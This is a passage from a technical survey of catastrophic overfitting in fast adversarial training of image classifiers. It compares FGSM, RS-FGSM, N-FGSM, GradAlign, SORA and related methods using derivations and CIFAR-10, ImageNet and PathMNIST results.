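The exact limit depends on the details of the run. De Jorge and colleagues used a similar network and schedule with three seeds, and reported that RS-FGSM already fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

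### Training only on the corners

Networks can become robust when they train only on corners, without images from inside the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran ten-step PGD training at 8/255 and moved every value of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε before the training step. The resulting networks had an average robust accuracy of 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. FGSM also trains on corners, but its networks ended at 0.00%.

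The researchers' PGD training started from the original image, so the networks did not need a random start or images from inside the box. The researchers concluded that what matters is using several gradients to find a corner where the loss is high.

Random starts did not help two-step PGD training either. With steps of ε/2, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 48.43% from the original image and 45.06% from a random start. Doubling the step size raised the random-start accuracy to 48.07%. These results are consistent with the random start using up part of a limited number of steps.

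The corner experiment shows that a network can become robust without variety in its training images if the attack is strong, but variety may still help when the attack is weak. In Wong and colleagues' single-step experiments on MNIST, a uniform start did far better than random changes of a fixed size, and the corner experiment does not explain why.

### The length of an RS-FGSM perturbation

FGSM changes almost every value by exactly ε. RS-FGSM changes many values by less, and one can calculate how much less on average. Take a pixel value with a positive slope. Its random start is uniform between −ε and ε, and the gradient step adds α, which can be anything from 0 to 2ε. Without clipping, the final change would be uniform between α − ε and α + ε. Clipping moves everything above ε back to ε, which affects a share α/(2ε) of the cases. The average squared change is therefore

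(1/(2ε)) · [ ∫ u² du from α − ε to ε, plus α·ε² ] = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

A negative slope gives the same result by symmetry. At α = 1.25ε, the three terms are 0.333ε², 0.781ε² and −0.326ε², which sum to 0.789ε². The square root is 0.89ε, so at a budget of 8/255 the typical change is about 7/255.

| Gradient step α | Typical change | At a budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise only) | 0.58ε | 4.6/255 |
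| ε | 0.82ε | 6.5/255 |
| 1.25ε | 0.89ε | 7.1/255 |
| 2ε | ε | 8/255 |

The Euclidean length of the whole perturbation is approximately the typical change times √n, where n is the number of values. This product is an upper bound on the average length, but with thousands of values the two are almost equal.

The calculation treats the sign of each slope as independent of that value's own random start, which is not exactly true because the gradient is computed at the displaced image. At α = 1.25ε, the typical change would be 0.76ε if every slope pointed back towards the original value, and ε if every slope pointed away from it, because every value would then end at the edge. With 3,072 values, a single value's displacement rarely determines the sign of its slope, so 0.89ε should be close. Clipping also keeps the perturbation from being longer than √n·ε, the length of FGSM's.

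Wong and colleagues' runs with different step sizes fit this account reasonably well. At a step of 16/255, where training collapsed, the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. The longest step they used without training collapsing, 11/255, gives a typical change of 7.4/255.

### Why a shorter perturbation should help

The error of a linear approximation to the loss grows with the square of the distance, so shrinking a perturbation to 0.89 of its length reduces the error by 21% but the predicted increase in loss by only 11%. A single gradient therefore predicts the loss at the end of the shorter step more accurately.

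This argument relies on a smooth loss, and a ReLU network has kinks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the straight-line error directly on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. They started with perturbations at the corners of the box of size 8/255 and set a growing share of the values to zero, which shortens the perturbation without changing its max norm. The error depended strongly on the length for both random corners and FGSM perturbations, and was much larger for FGSM. They found the same pattern in an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one.

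### A shorter step without randomness

If the random start only shortens the perturbation, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with a gradient step of 7/255, matching the typical length of RS-FGSM's perturbations at a budget of 8/255. They used early stopping for all three methods and tested every network at 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
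|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| RS-FGSM, step 10/255 | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

Shortening the step by one brightness level raised robust accuracy by 9 percentage points, nearly to that of RS-FGSM. The full-step runs presumably did worse because they collapsed earlier, so early stopping kept a network that had trained for less time.

This is good evidence that randomness is unnecessary at this budget, but weaker evidence that length is the cause, because the two methods are also about equally strong as attacks. On a linear loss, a step of 7/255 raises the loss 87.5% as much as a full FGSM step, and RS-FGSM raises it 86% as much. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a shorter perturbation from that of a weaker attack. Early stopping also hides any collapse near the end of training.

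Training with a shorter step works less well than PGD training at larger budgets, because a network trained with steps of 7/255 never has to classify an image at the edge of a larger box.

### Results that length does not explain

Perturbation length alone does not explain the budgets at which each method fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that RS-FGSM training still worked at a budget of 9/255, where its perturbations have a typical change of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 8/255 produces perturbations of the same length, but its average robust accuracy was 0.02% without early stopping. Plain FGSM fails somewhere between 6/255 and 7/255, so if only length mattered, RS-FGSM should have failed before 8/255. However, De Jorge and colleagues found that RS-FGSM failed at smaller budgets, which fits the length explanation better, so this objection depends on which runs are taken as typical.

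Wong and colleagues' MNIST experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The typical change is 0.71ε for R+FGSM and 0.82ε for a uniform start with a step of ε, yet training with the larger perturbations produced far more robust networks. The formula depends only on sizes, so it doesn't explain this difference.

An ImageNet run contradicts the account most directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 at three budgets and measured these accuracies under PGD:

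| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

At 6/255, RS-FGSM collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM trained normally. RS-FGSM failed even though its perturbations were shorter, with a typical change of only 5.3/255. It was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 36.6% compared with 51.5% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledged that this contradicts their CIFAR-10 and SVHN results. They left the matter open, and ImageNet training takes too much computation to repeat easily over several seeds. A single collapse could be bad luck, but it shows that training can fail with a random start even when it works without one.

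In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues also avoided collapse with N-FGSM, whose perturbations are longer on average than those of RS-FGSM. Shortening the perturbation is therefore not the only way to avoid collapse.

### Gradient alignment

The length account explains why a shorter step makes the linear approximation better, but not why the approximation suddenly fails in the middle of training. To follow this change, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as the average of

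cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),

where both gradients are with respect to the input, η is uniform in the box of size ε, and the average runs over images and random displacements. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal.

The earlier two-pixel example shows how the measure responds to changes in the gradient. The slopes at the image are 40 and 20, and the second slope falls by 3000 per unit as the second pixel gets brighter. If η raises the second pixel by 0.02, the gradient becomes (40, −40), and its cosine with the original gradient is 0.32. If η lowers the pixel by 0.02, the gradient becomes (40, 80) and the cosine is 0.80. The average of the two cosines is 0.56.

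The cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so alignment can be perfect even when the loss is nonlinear. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient is always a multiple of the weights, so alignment is exactly 1 and FGSM is exact. For a single-step attack, a change in the gradient's direction matters much more than a change in its length.

In the FGSM run at 8/255 described earlier, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that accuracy under PGD dropped to zero. The input gradients within the perturbation budget had become almost orthogonal to each other, so the gradient at the image contained little information about the gradient elsewhere. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time.

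*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* repeats plain FGSM training at 8/255 with much more frequent measurements, because measuring once per epoch cannot show which change came first. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

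Measurements every 50 batches in three runs showed a slower start, with the cosine declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. This order fits the view that the gradient first becomes a poor guide, then training no longer includes difficult images and the network loses its robustness. It does not prove that view, because some other change in the network could cause both declines.

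### How one filter can cause the collapse

It is hard to see which part of a deep network makes the gradients diverge, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the smallest network that still collapses. Theirs has a single convolutional layer with four filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels. The filter outputs pass through ReLUs and then directly into the class scores. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the ResNet. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require great depth or a huge number of parameters.

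After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. Unlike the other three, this filter kept growing, as did its outgoing weights. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

A textbook Laplace filter shows why noise has such a large effect. It multiplies the central pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it, so its output in an evenly coloured area is zero. Uniform noise of up to 10/255 on each pixel changes that output by about 0.10, so the output then consists entirely of noise. By contrast, a filter that averages nine pixels outputs 0.5 in a mid-grey area, and the same noise changes that by less than 0.01.

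This sensitivity changes the gradient because of the ReLUs. An input gradient passes through a ReLU only if it is active, meaning that the ReLU's input is positive. In the collapsed network, the edge filter's outputs were mostly negative on the original image, so most of its ReLUs were inactive. Adding noise made nearly half of them active.

For a network with one filter, non-overlapping image patches and equal outgoing weights, gradient alignment reduces to a count:

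alignment = (patches active both times) / √(patches active before × patches active after).

Suppose the filter is active on 10 of 1,000 patches before the noise and on 500 afterwards. Even if the original 10 all stay active, alignment is only 10/√5000, or 0.14. The gradient at the original image includes contributions from only those 10 patches, so an attacker who uses it has almost no information about the other 490.

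This example shows one complete mechanism, from a filter to a failed attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in their ResNet, so it is uncertain whether deep networks fail in the same way.

### Why training starts with aligned gradients

Collapse comes after a period in which FGSM training works well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain this by proving that a one-layer convolutional network starts out with high gradient alignment. They assume random Gaussian weights, no biases, and image patches whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. As the numbers of filters and patches grow, gradient alignment is at least

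the larger of 0.5 and 1 − √( 2·E[exp(−s²/ε²)] ),

where s is the response of a filter to a patch, divided by the length of the filter's weight vector, and E is the average over random filters and patches.

The value 0.5 comes from symmetry. The noise is as likely to raise a filter's response as to lower it, so a ReLU that is active on the original patch stays active with a probability of at least 0.5, however large the budget.

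The other expression uses the size s of the patch's response. Noise can switch off an active ReLU only if it contributes more than the patch does, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−s²/(2ε²)). If s is 0.1 and ε is 8/255, the bound is 0.6%. For a patch of 27 values, a typical response is much larger, about 0.58, while the noise contributes about 0.018, so the noise switches roughly one ReLU in a hundred and alignment is close to 1.

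For budgets up to 0.1, Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculated alignments between 0.7 and 1 for such networks at initialisation. Their trained four-filter network had an alignment of 0.12 after its collapse, which is lower than the theorem allows for random weights. The ResNet-18 is outside the theorem's scope, but its alignment also fell, from 0.85 before training to 0.04 after the collapse.

The guarantee ends once training changes the weights. The proof relies on most filter responses being large compared with the noise, but an edge filter barely responds in the smooth areas that make up much of a photograph. So the theorem explains why FGSM is a good training attack at first, but it cannot predict when, or whether, a network will learn a filter that makes the attack fail.

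### Does this explain the attack of 2017?

The shorter perturbation does not explain why R+Step-LL succeeded. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, the random step shortened the perturbation to a typical change of about 11 brightness levels at a budget of 16. But a shorter step along the original gradient did no extra damage to the trained Inception v3, as the earlier comparison with Kurakin and colleagues' measurements showed.

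The random step helps for different reasons in training and in the 2017 attack. During training, the network can still change in response to the attack, and shortening the perturbations helps keep the loss from curving. The 2017 attack targets a fixed network whose loss already curves near the image, so the random step helps by moving the point where the attacker computes the gradient. Shortening the perturbation does not correct a misleading gradient.

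Gradient alignment partly explains the effect of the random step in both settings. If alignment is near zero, the gradient at the image is a poor guide, and a random step will produce a very different gradient, but not necessarily a better one. If the gradients at all points in the box were nearly orthogonal to one another, the gradient at the displaced image would also be a poor guide a short distance away. The random step helps only if the loss is closer to linear away from the image than near it, as Tramèr and colleagues suggested.

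Both cases may occur. The random step was very effective against the trained Inception v3 but made almost no difference against Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment as Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it cannot separate these cases, because it always compares the gradient at a random point with the gradient at the original image. Separating them would also require comparing the gradients at pairs of random points.

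### GradAlign

If falling alignment causes the collapse, keeping alignment high should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a penalty called GradAlign, which they add to the loss on the FGSM-perturbed images:

L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y) + λ·[ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ].

The term in brackets is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are orthogonal. The constant λ sets its weight, and they used 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. Unlike local linearity regularisation (LLR), the method needs no search for the point where linearity fails worst, since a single random point is enough. These are the CIFAR-10 results without early stopping:

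| Training | Unaltered, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Unaltered, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

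At 16/255, FGSM with GradAlign was the only single-step method that did not collapse. Two-step PGD averaged 9.92%, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Adding GradAlign stabilised that method too. At 8/255, two-step PGD did not collapse, and adding GradAlign gave no benefit.

The penalty also prevented collapse under much harder conditions, both in training for up to 200 epochs at 8/255 and in training at 24/255 and 32/255. At 32/255, however, accuracy on unaltered images was only 23.07%, too low for practical use. A wide range of λ worked at 16/255. Values between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, while weaker penalties let some runs collapse.

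These results are the best evidence that the loss of alignment helps cause the collapse, because the collapse disappeared when Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed the alignment directly. They also tried FGSM training with each of two related penalties, the CURE penalty on the change in the gradient and a penalty on the gradient's length. Both came within a percentage point of GradAlign at 8/255 but were less effective at the larger budget of 16/255, where CURE reached 25.38% and the length penalty gave an unstable average of 13.64%. They attribute GradAlign's advantage to its dependence on direction alone, since a network cannot lower the penalty just by making its gradients shorter.

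The GradAlign penalty keeps the single-step attack accurate, and training on the attack's perturbations makes the network robust. Aligned gradients alone are not enough. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied GradAlign while training on unaltered images, robustness did not improve significantly. A linear classifier also has perfectly aligned gradients and is still easy to attack.

GradAlign was also less robust than multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD was 2.5 percentage points ahead at 8/255 and 4.4 points ahead at 16/255. On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign reached 42.08% and ten-step PGD 52.08%. At 8/255, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with GradAlign fell from 47.58% under PGD to 44.54% under AutoAttack, still above RS-FGSM's 42.80%. At 16/255, it fell from 28.88% to 20.56%, so the PGD figures in the table are too optimistic for that budget. On ImageNet, plain FGSM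 did not collapse at any of the three budgets, so GradAlign had no collapse to prevent, and its accuracy of 20.3% at 6/255 was about the same as plain FGSM's.

The main drawback of GradAlign is that training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Lowering the penalty requires computing how the input gradients change with the parameters, which means backpropagating through an earlier backpropagation. Two-step PGD needs only about one and a half times as many forward and backward passes as FGSM, and at 8/255 it was slightly more robust than GradAlign. GradAlign's extra computation is therefore useful mainly at perturbation sizes where two-step PGD collapses.

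Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, compared the class scores at the two points instead of the gradients. Their version took half the training time and performed better. They then found they could drop the comparison too and keep only the noise added to the images.

GradAlign remains a standard comparison for newer methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) tests more than twenty fast training methods with the same network architectures and training settings, and without additional data. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* cites its scores for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, where GradAlign reaches 47.99% and RS-FGSM reaches 43.09%. The standard deviation between seeds is 5.33 percentage points for RS-FGSM and 0.62 for GradAlign. Several newer fast methods score between 49% and 50%. The benchmark keeps the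 model from the epoch with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which reduces the effect of a collapse, and even plain FGSM scores 37.28%.

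## Larger noise and steps fitted to curvature (2021 to 2026)

GradAlign stopped single-step training from collapsing at large budgets, but it tripled the training time. In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues reached about the same robustness by adding more noise, which takes almost no time to generate. Their method, N-FGSM, has three steps:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount, drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε.
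2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image and move every value by ε in the direction of its slope.
3. Train on the result without clipping the changes to the budget.

With a budget of 8 brightness levels, noise might raise a value from 100 to 112, and the gradient step might then raise it to 120. The total change can reach 24 levels, three times the budget, although the attacks used for testing stay within 8.

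### Noise as data augmentation

In R+FGSM and RS-FGSM, the random step is part of the attack, so it shares the budget with the gradient step. De Jorge and colleagues instead treat the noise as data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering training images, for example by cropping or mirroring them. An attack on an augmented image starts from that image, so they saw no reason to clip around the original.

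Clipping would cancel much of the gradient step. In the example, it would bring the value back from 120 to 108. The noise alone would also have been clipped to 108, so the gradient step would have added nothing. On average over noise values between −2ε and 2ε, clipping halves the gradient step's contribution. Without clipping, N-FGSM raises a linear loss by the same amount as FGSM on average. In tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clipping reduced robust accuracy, and the reduction grew with the noise.

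De Jorge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at each budget. These are the average accuracies over three seeds under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts:

| Training | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 46.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 48.12% | 41.56% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| GradAlign | 48.14% | 40.75% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
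| PGD, 2 steps | 49.58% | 43.30% | 38.13% | 9.60% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 51.33% | 45.02% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

The paper's main text says that RS-FGSM fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but these detailed results show the collapse only at 10/255, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also found it.

N-FGSM matched GradAlign in a third of the time, but ten-step PGD stayed 3.2 percentage points ahead at 8/255 and 4.6 points ahead at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise from its default to 3ε on SVHN at 12/255 and to 4ε for a wider network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

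The ImageNet results of de Jorge and colleagues conflict with those Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2020. At 6/255, plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08%, while RS-FGSM reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. In the 2020 results, only RS-FGSM collapsed. Both comparisons seem to rest on single runs, so the outcome at this budget may depend on chance or on the training schedule. N-FGSM also benefited from a learning rate change that de Jorge and colleagues made by accident while debugging.

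### Longer perturbations without collapse

N-FGSM lengthens the perturbation, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that the random start helps by shortening it. Uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε has a mean square of 4ε²/3, and the gradient step adds ε², for a total of 7ε²/3. The root-mean-square change is therefore 1.53ε, compared with ε for FGSM and 0.89ε for RS-FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, the N-FGSM change is about 12/255, yet N-FGSM avoids the collapse seen with FGSM.

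A more detailed test varied the noise and the step separately at 8/255. The typical changes in this table follow from the same formula:

| Noise limit | Gradient step | Typical change | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | ε | 1.04ε | 81.54% | 47.93% |
| 0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.28ε | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| ε | ε | 1.15ε | 81.57% | 48.16% |
| ε | 1.25ε | 1.38ε | 77.32% | 49.68% |
| 2ε | ε | 1.53ε | 80.58% | 48.12% |
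| 2ε | 1.25ε | 1.70ε | 76.49% | 49.77% |

The only combination that collapsed has a typical change in the middle of the range. With a step of ε, noise of at most four brightness levels prevented collapse, even though it made the perturbation slightly longer than FGSM's. A longer step needed more noise. With a noise limit of ε, a step of 1.5ε also reduced robust accuracy to zero.

The length account doesn't explain why noise prevents the collapse, even if length is measured from the noisy image, where training computes the gradient. Measured from there, the straight-line approximation has to hold only over the gradient step. But N-FGSM's step is ε, the same as FGSM's, and RS-FGSM's step has a typical size of 0.95ε after clipping, which is hardly shorter. Shortening the step does help, as the 2020 experiment with steps of 7/255 showed, but noise must have a separate effect.

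Larger perturbations alone do not have this effect. When de Jorge and colleagues trained RS-FGSM at 12/255 and tested it at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to zero. Training on noise without a gradient step gave some robustness at small budgets and little at large ones. Switching to Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly identical results in every combination.

De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth. In their plots, the loss around a test image was close to linear after N-FGSM training and badly distorted after FGSM or RS-FGSM training had collapsed, but the plots do not show how noise produces this difference. They also cite a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop that training with noise amounts to penalizing how steeply a network's outputs change. Tramèr and colleagues had used a random step to escape peaks in the loss of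 a trained network, whereas noise during training may prevent the peaks from forming.

### Fitting the step to the curvature

N-FGSM uses the same step throughout training, however much the loss bends. Mazdak Teymourian, Ramtin Moslemi and colleagues developed *SORA* to adjust it. Their rule follows from the quadratic approximation. Write S for the sum of the absolute slopes and C for the second derivative along the sign direction p. A step of length a then changes the loss by

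aS + ½a²C.

If C is negative, this is largest at a = −S/C. Computing C directly would take extra work, but a trial step of length α reveals it. The gradient g′ after the trial step satisfies p·g′ = S + αC, so the share of the slope that remains is

v = p·g′/S = 1 + αC/S.

Solving for C gives the best step, α/(1 − v).

In the earlier curved example, the slope along p starts at 60 and falls by 3000 per unit of distance. After a trial step of 8/255, it has fallen by 94, to −34, so v is −0.57. The best step is 0.0314/1.57 = 0.02, which is where the loss peaks. A negative v means the trial step passed the peak, and a v between 0 and 1 means it stopped short. If v is 1 or more, the slope has not fallen, and the method takes the longest step it allows.

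The rule is less exact for the kinked loss of a ReLU network. In the earlier example, the slope drops from 60 to −40 at a distance of 0.01. The rule gives a step of 0.019, nearly twice the distance to the peak. That step still raises the loss by 0.25, while the full step of 8/255 lowers it by the same amount.

Computing g′ for each batch before choosing its step would need another gradient. SORA avoids this by using the gradient from the previous weight update. Training already runs backpropagation on the perturbed images, and extending it to the input adds almost no work. The method then departs from the formula in several ways:

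- It keeps a running average of v over batches, in which each new batch has a weight of 5%.
- It fixes the numerator at 0.02 and limits the step to 2ε.
- It starts from uniform noise within ε, gives each pixel value its own random step between zero and the calculated length, and does not clip to the budget.

Teymourian and colleagues write that fixing the numerator does not affect the validity of the derivation as long as the fixed value is small, but it does change the result. If every value took the full step and the loss were quadratic, the rule would settle at the geometric mean of 0.02 and the true best step. With a true best step of 0.005, for example, it would settle at 0.01. The step still shortens when the curvature grows, but by less than the derivation requires.

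At a budget of 8/255, the rule reaches its upper limit whenever v is at least 0.68, which happened on CIFAR-10 in all but a few early batches. At that limit, SORA was simply a random method, with a start within 8 levels and steps between 0 and 16 levels. Its typical change is 1.29ε, again larger than FGSM's. Its success on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence for random variation than for measuring curvature.

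On PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue, the rule adjusted the step throughout training. These are the accuracies on unaltered images and under AutoAttack at 8/255 on PathMNIST and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
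| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM's noise was not enough on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues used its default settings and also searched for better ones. For the methods they tuned, they found either no setting that worked on PathMNIST or one that worked there but did much worse on other data.

On PathMNIST, the complete SORA method reached 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.23% without the adaptive step and to 34.08% with clipping to the budget. Removing the random step lengths barely changed it, at 45.35%. The curvature rule therefore accounted for most of the improvement on PathMNIST, the dataset where it was active.

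Other methods adjust the step with less information about curvature. ATAS, by Zhichao Huang and colleagues (2022), shortens an image's step as its gradient gets longer. With the settings recommended for CIFAR-10, a gradient of length 0.01 gives a step of ε, and one of length 0.09 gives a step of 0.2ε. Gradients become much longer during a collapse, so ATAS takes smaller steps when the loss is likely to be curved. A 2025 method by Jie-Chao Zhao and colleagues sets each image's step according to how similar the random noise is to the gradient direction.

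Zeinab Golgooni and colleagues (2021) proposed MultiGrad, which computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the input values whose gradients have the same sign in all three. If the signs were random, only a quarter of the values would change. De Jorge and colleagues measured 47.29% robust accuracy for MultiGrad at 8/255, slightly below N-FGSM, which needs half the computation. At 16/255, MultiGrad's accuracy averaged 16.35% and varied widely between seeds.

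### A free measure of alignment

SORA's gradients also give an early warning of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues define perturbation alignment, or PertAlign, as the cosine between the gradient at the random start and the gradient at the perturbed image. GradAlign instead compares the gradients at the original image and at a random nearby point, which requires extra computation.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the slopes are 40 and 20, and the second slope falls by 3000 per unit. After a sign step of 8/255, the gradient is (40, −74), and its cosine with the original gradient is 0.03. A random displacement of the same size would lower the second pixel half the time, which turns the gradient less, so the average cosine would be 0.37. PertAlign is lower because it measures alignment in the direction that training uses.

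PertAlign's cosine indicates whether the gradient still points in the same direction, while SORA's v indicates how far the gradient's slope will keep raising the loss. If the gradient halves in length without turning, the cosine is 1 and v is 0.5.

In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775. The accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825, so a training program would have had about 50 batches in which it could have intervened. Teymourian and colleagues say that PertAlign consistently gives earlier warning than other measures. In this run, however, the GradAlign cosine began to fall at the same batch, and PertAlign's advantage was that it needed no extra gradient.

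### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, and moved test images forwards and backwards along the sign direction. Accuracy was high at 6/255 and −2/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists particular step sizes and fails at others, including some much smaller ones.

This is the degenerate solution of 2017, viewed along a single line. Teymourian and colleagues attribute it to perturbations that vary too little in size or direction, and say random starts work because they add variety. They note that widening the noise range by a factor of k multiplies the volume of possible starting points by k raised to the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, doubling the range multiplies the volume by 2³⁰⁷².

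Such volumes explain little about training, because training draws only one point per image in each epoch. De Jorge and colleagues' results also contradict a simple explanation based on volume. With a step of ε, they found nearly equal robust accuracies for noise limits of 0.5ε, ε and 2ε, even though the volumes differ enormously.

Varying the perturbation size is not enough either. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget for every training image, and their network still failed under iterated attacks. Networks trained on the corners found by ten-step PGD, however, became robust even though their perturbations had a fixed size. Epsilon overfitting describes the shape of the loss after a collapse well, but a lack of variety in size leads to collapse only when the attack is also too weak to find the remaining high losses.

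### When the gradient step lowers the loss

When the loss is curved enough, a gradient step can leave it lower than it was at the random start, which makes the input easier to classify. In his 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Runqi Lin calls such inputs abnormal adversarial examples. In the quadratic example, every step longer than 0.04 produces one.

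Lin links the onset of collapse to a feedback loop in which training on these examples further distorts the decision boundary, which then produces more of them. To break the loop, he adds a penalty proportional to their share of the batch. One term of the penalty measures how far the step lowered their loss, and another applies if their class scores changed more than those of normal examples. The penalty adds no gradient computation to the attack.

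Lin reports that suppressing these examples prevents collapse, which is evidence that they contribute to it. But an attack can fail without producing any. In the earlier degenerate-network example, FGSM raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, so the perturbed image counts as normal, although a step in the other direction would raise the loss to 3.00. In Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM run, the share of abnormal examples also changed later than the gradient cosines did. Abnormal examples therefore seem to worsen a collapse rather than start it.

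Lin's penalty also failed in the PathMNIST experiments, where adding it to N-FGSM gave 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than N-FGSM alone.

### Weights that drift without raising the training loss

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan tracked the network's weights through the collapse. In the FGSM training described earlier, robustness disappeared within 100 batches while accuracy on unaltered images rose. Pan also kept a running average of the weights in which each new batch counts for 0.05%, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or five epochs. The averaged network's accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed between 44% and 46% while the current network lost most of its robustness.

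To see what separated the two networks, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the current values and recomputed the training attack at each point:

weights(s) = average + s·(current − average), with s from 0 to 1.

Across twelve pairs of networks, the training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every path. On the paths after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly beyond s = 0.6. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that a robust network and a degenerate one can have the same training loss. These paths suggest that training can move from one to the other without crossing a region of high loss.

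Pan concludes that the weights drift because nothing in the training objective pulls them back. But the loss may be less flat than it appears, because the training protocol softens the labels with a smoothing factor of 0.4. If the target for the correct class is 0.64 and the other nine are 0.04 each, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44. A 7.5% change in the total could then be a sizeable part of the loss that training can reduce. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled at the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss considerably.

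Random drift also does not fully explain what happens in plain FGSM training. Pan found that resetting the weights to their average does not fix FGSM training, because the average eventually moves in the same direction. With no limit on resets, the procedure reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. This looks more like a steady push towards the degenerate solution than random drift.

The collapse was more spread out across images than the overall accuracy suggests. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images classified correctly by only a small margin tended to fail first. In a separately trained network, the images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

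After the collapse, accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86%, but the network failed under ten steps. Monitoring training with too few steps could therefore make a collapse look like an improvement.

### Perturbations as triggers

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to associate it with a chosen class. In their account, FGSM perturbations become triggers for the correct class, and the network processes them separately from the features of the image.

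This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016, in which a network uses the perturbation to identify the true label. Lin's thesis offers a related explanation based on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network resist the training attack without becoming robust.

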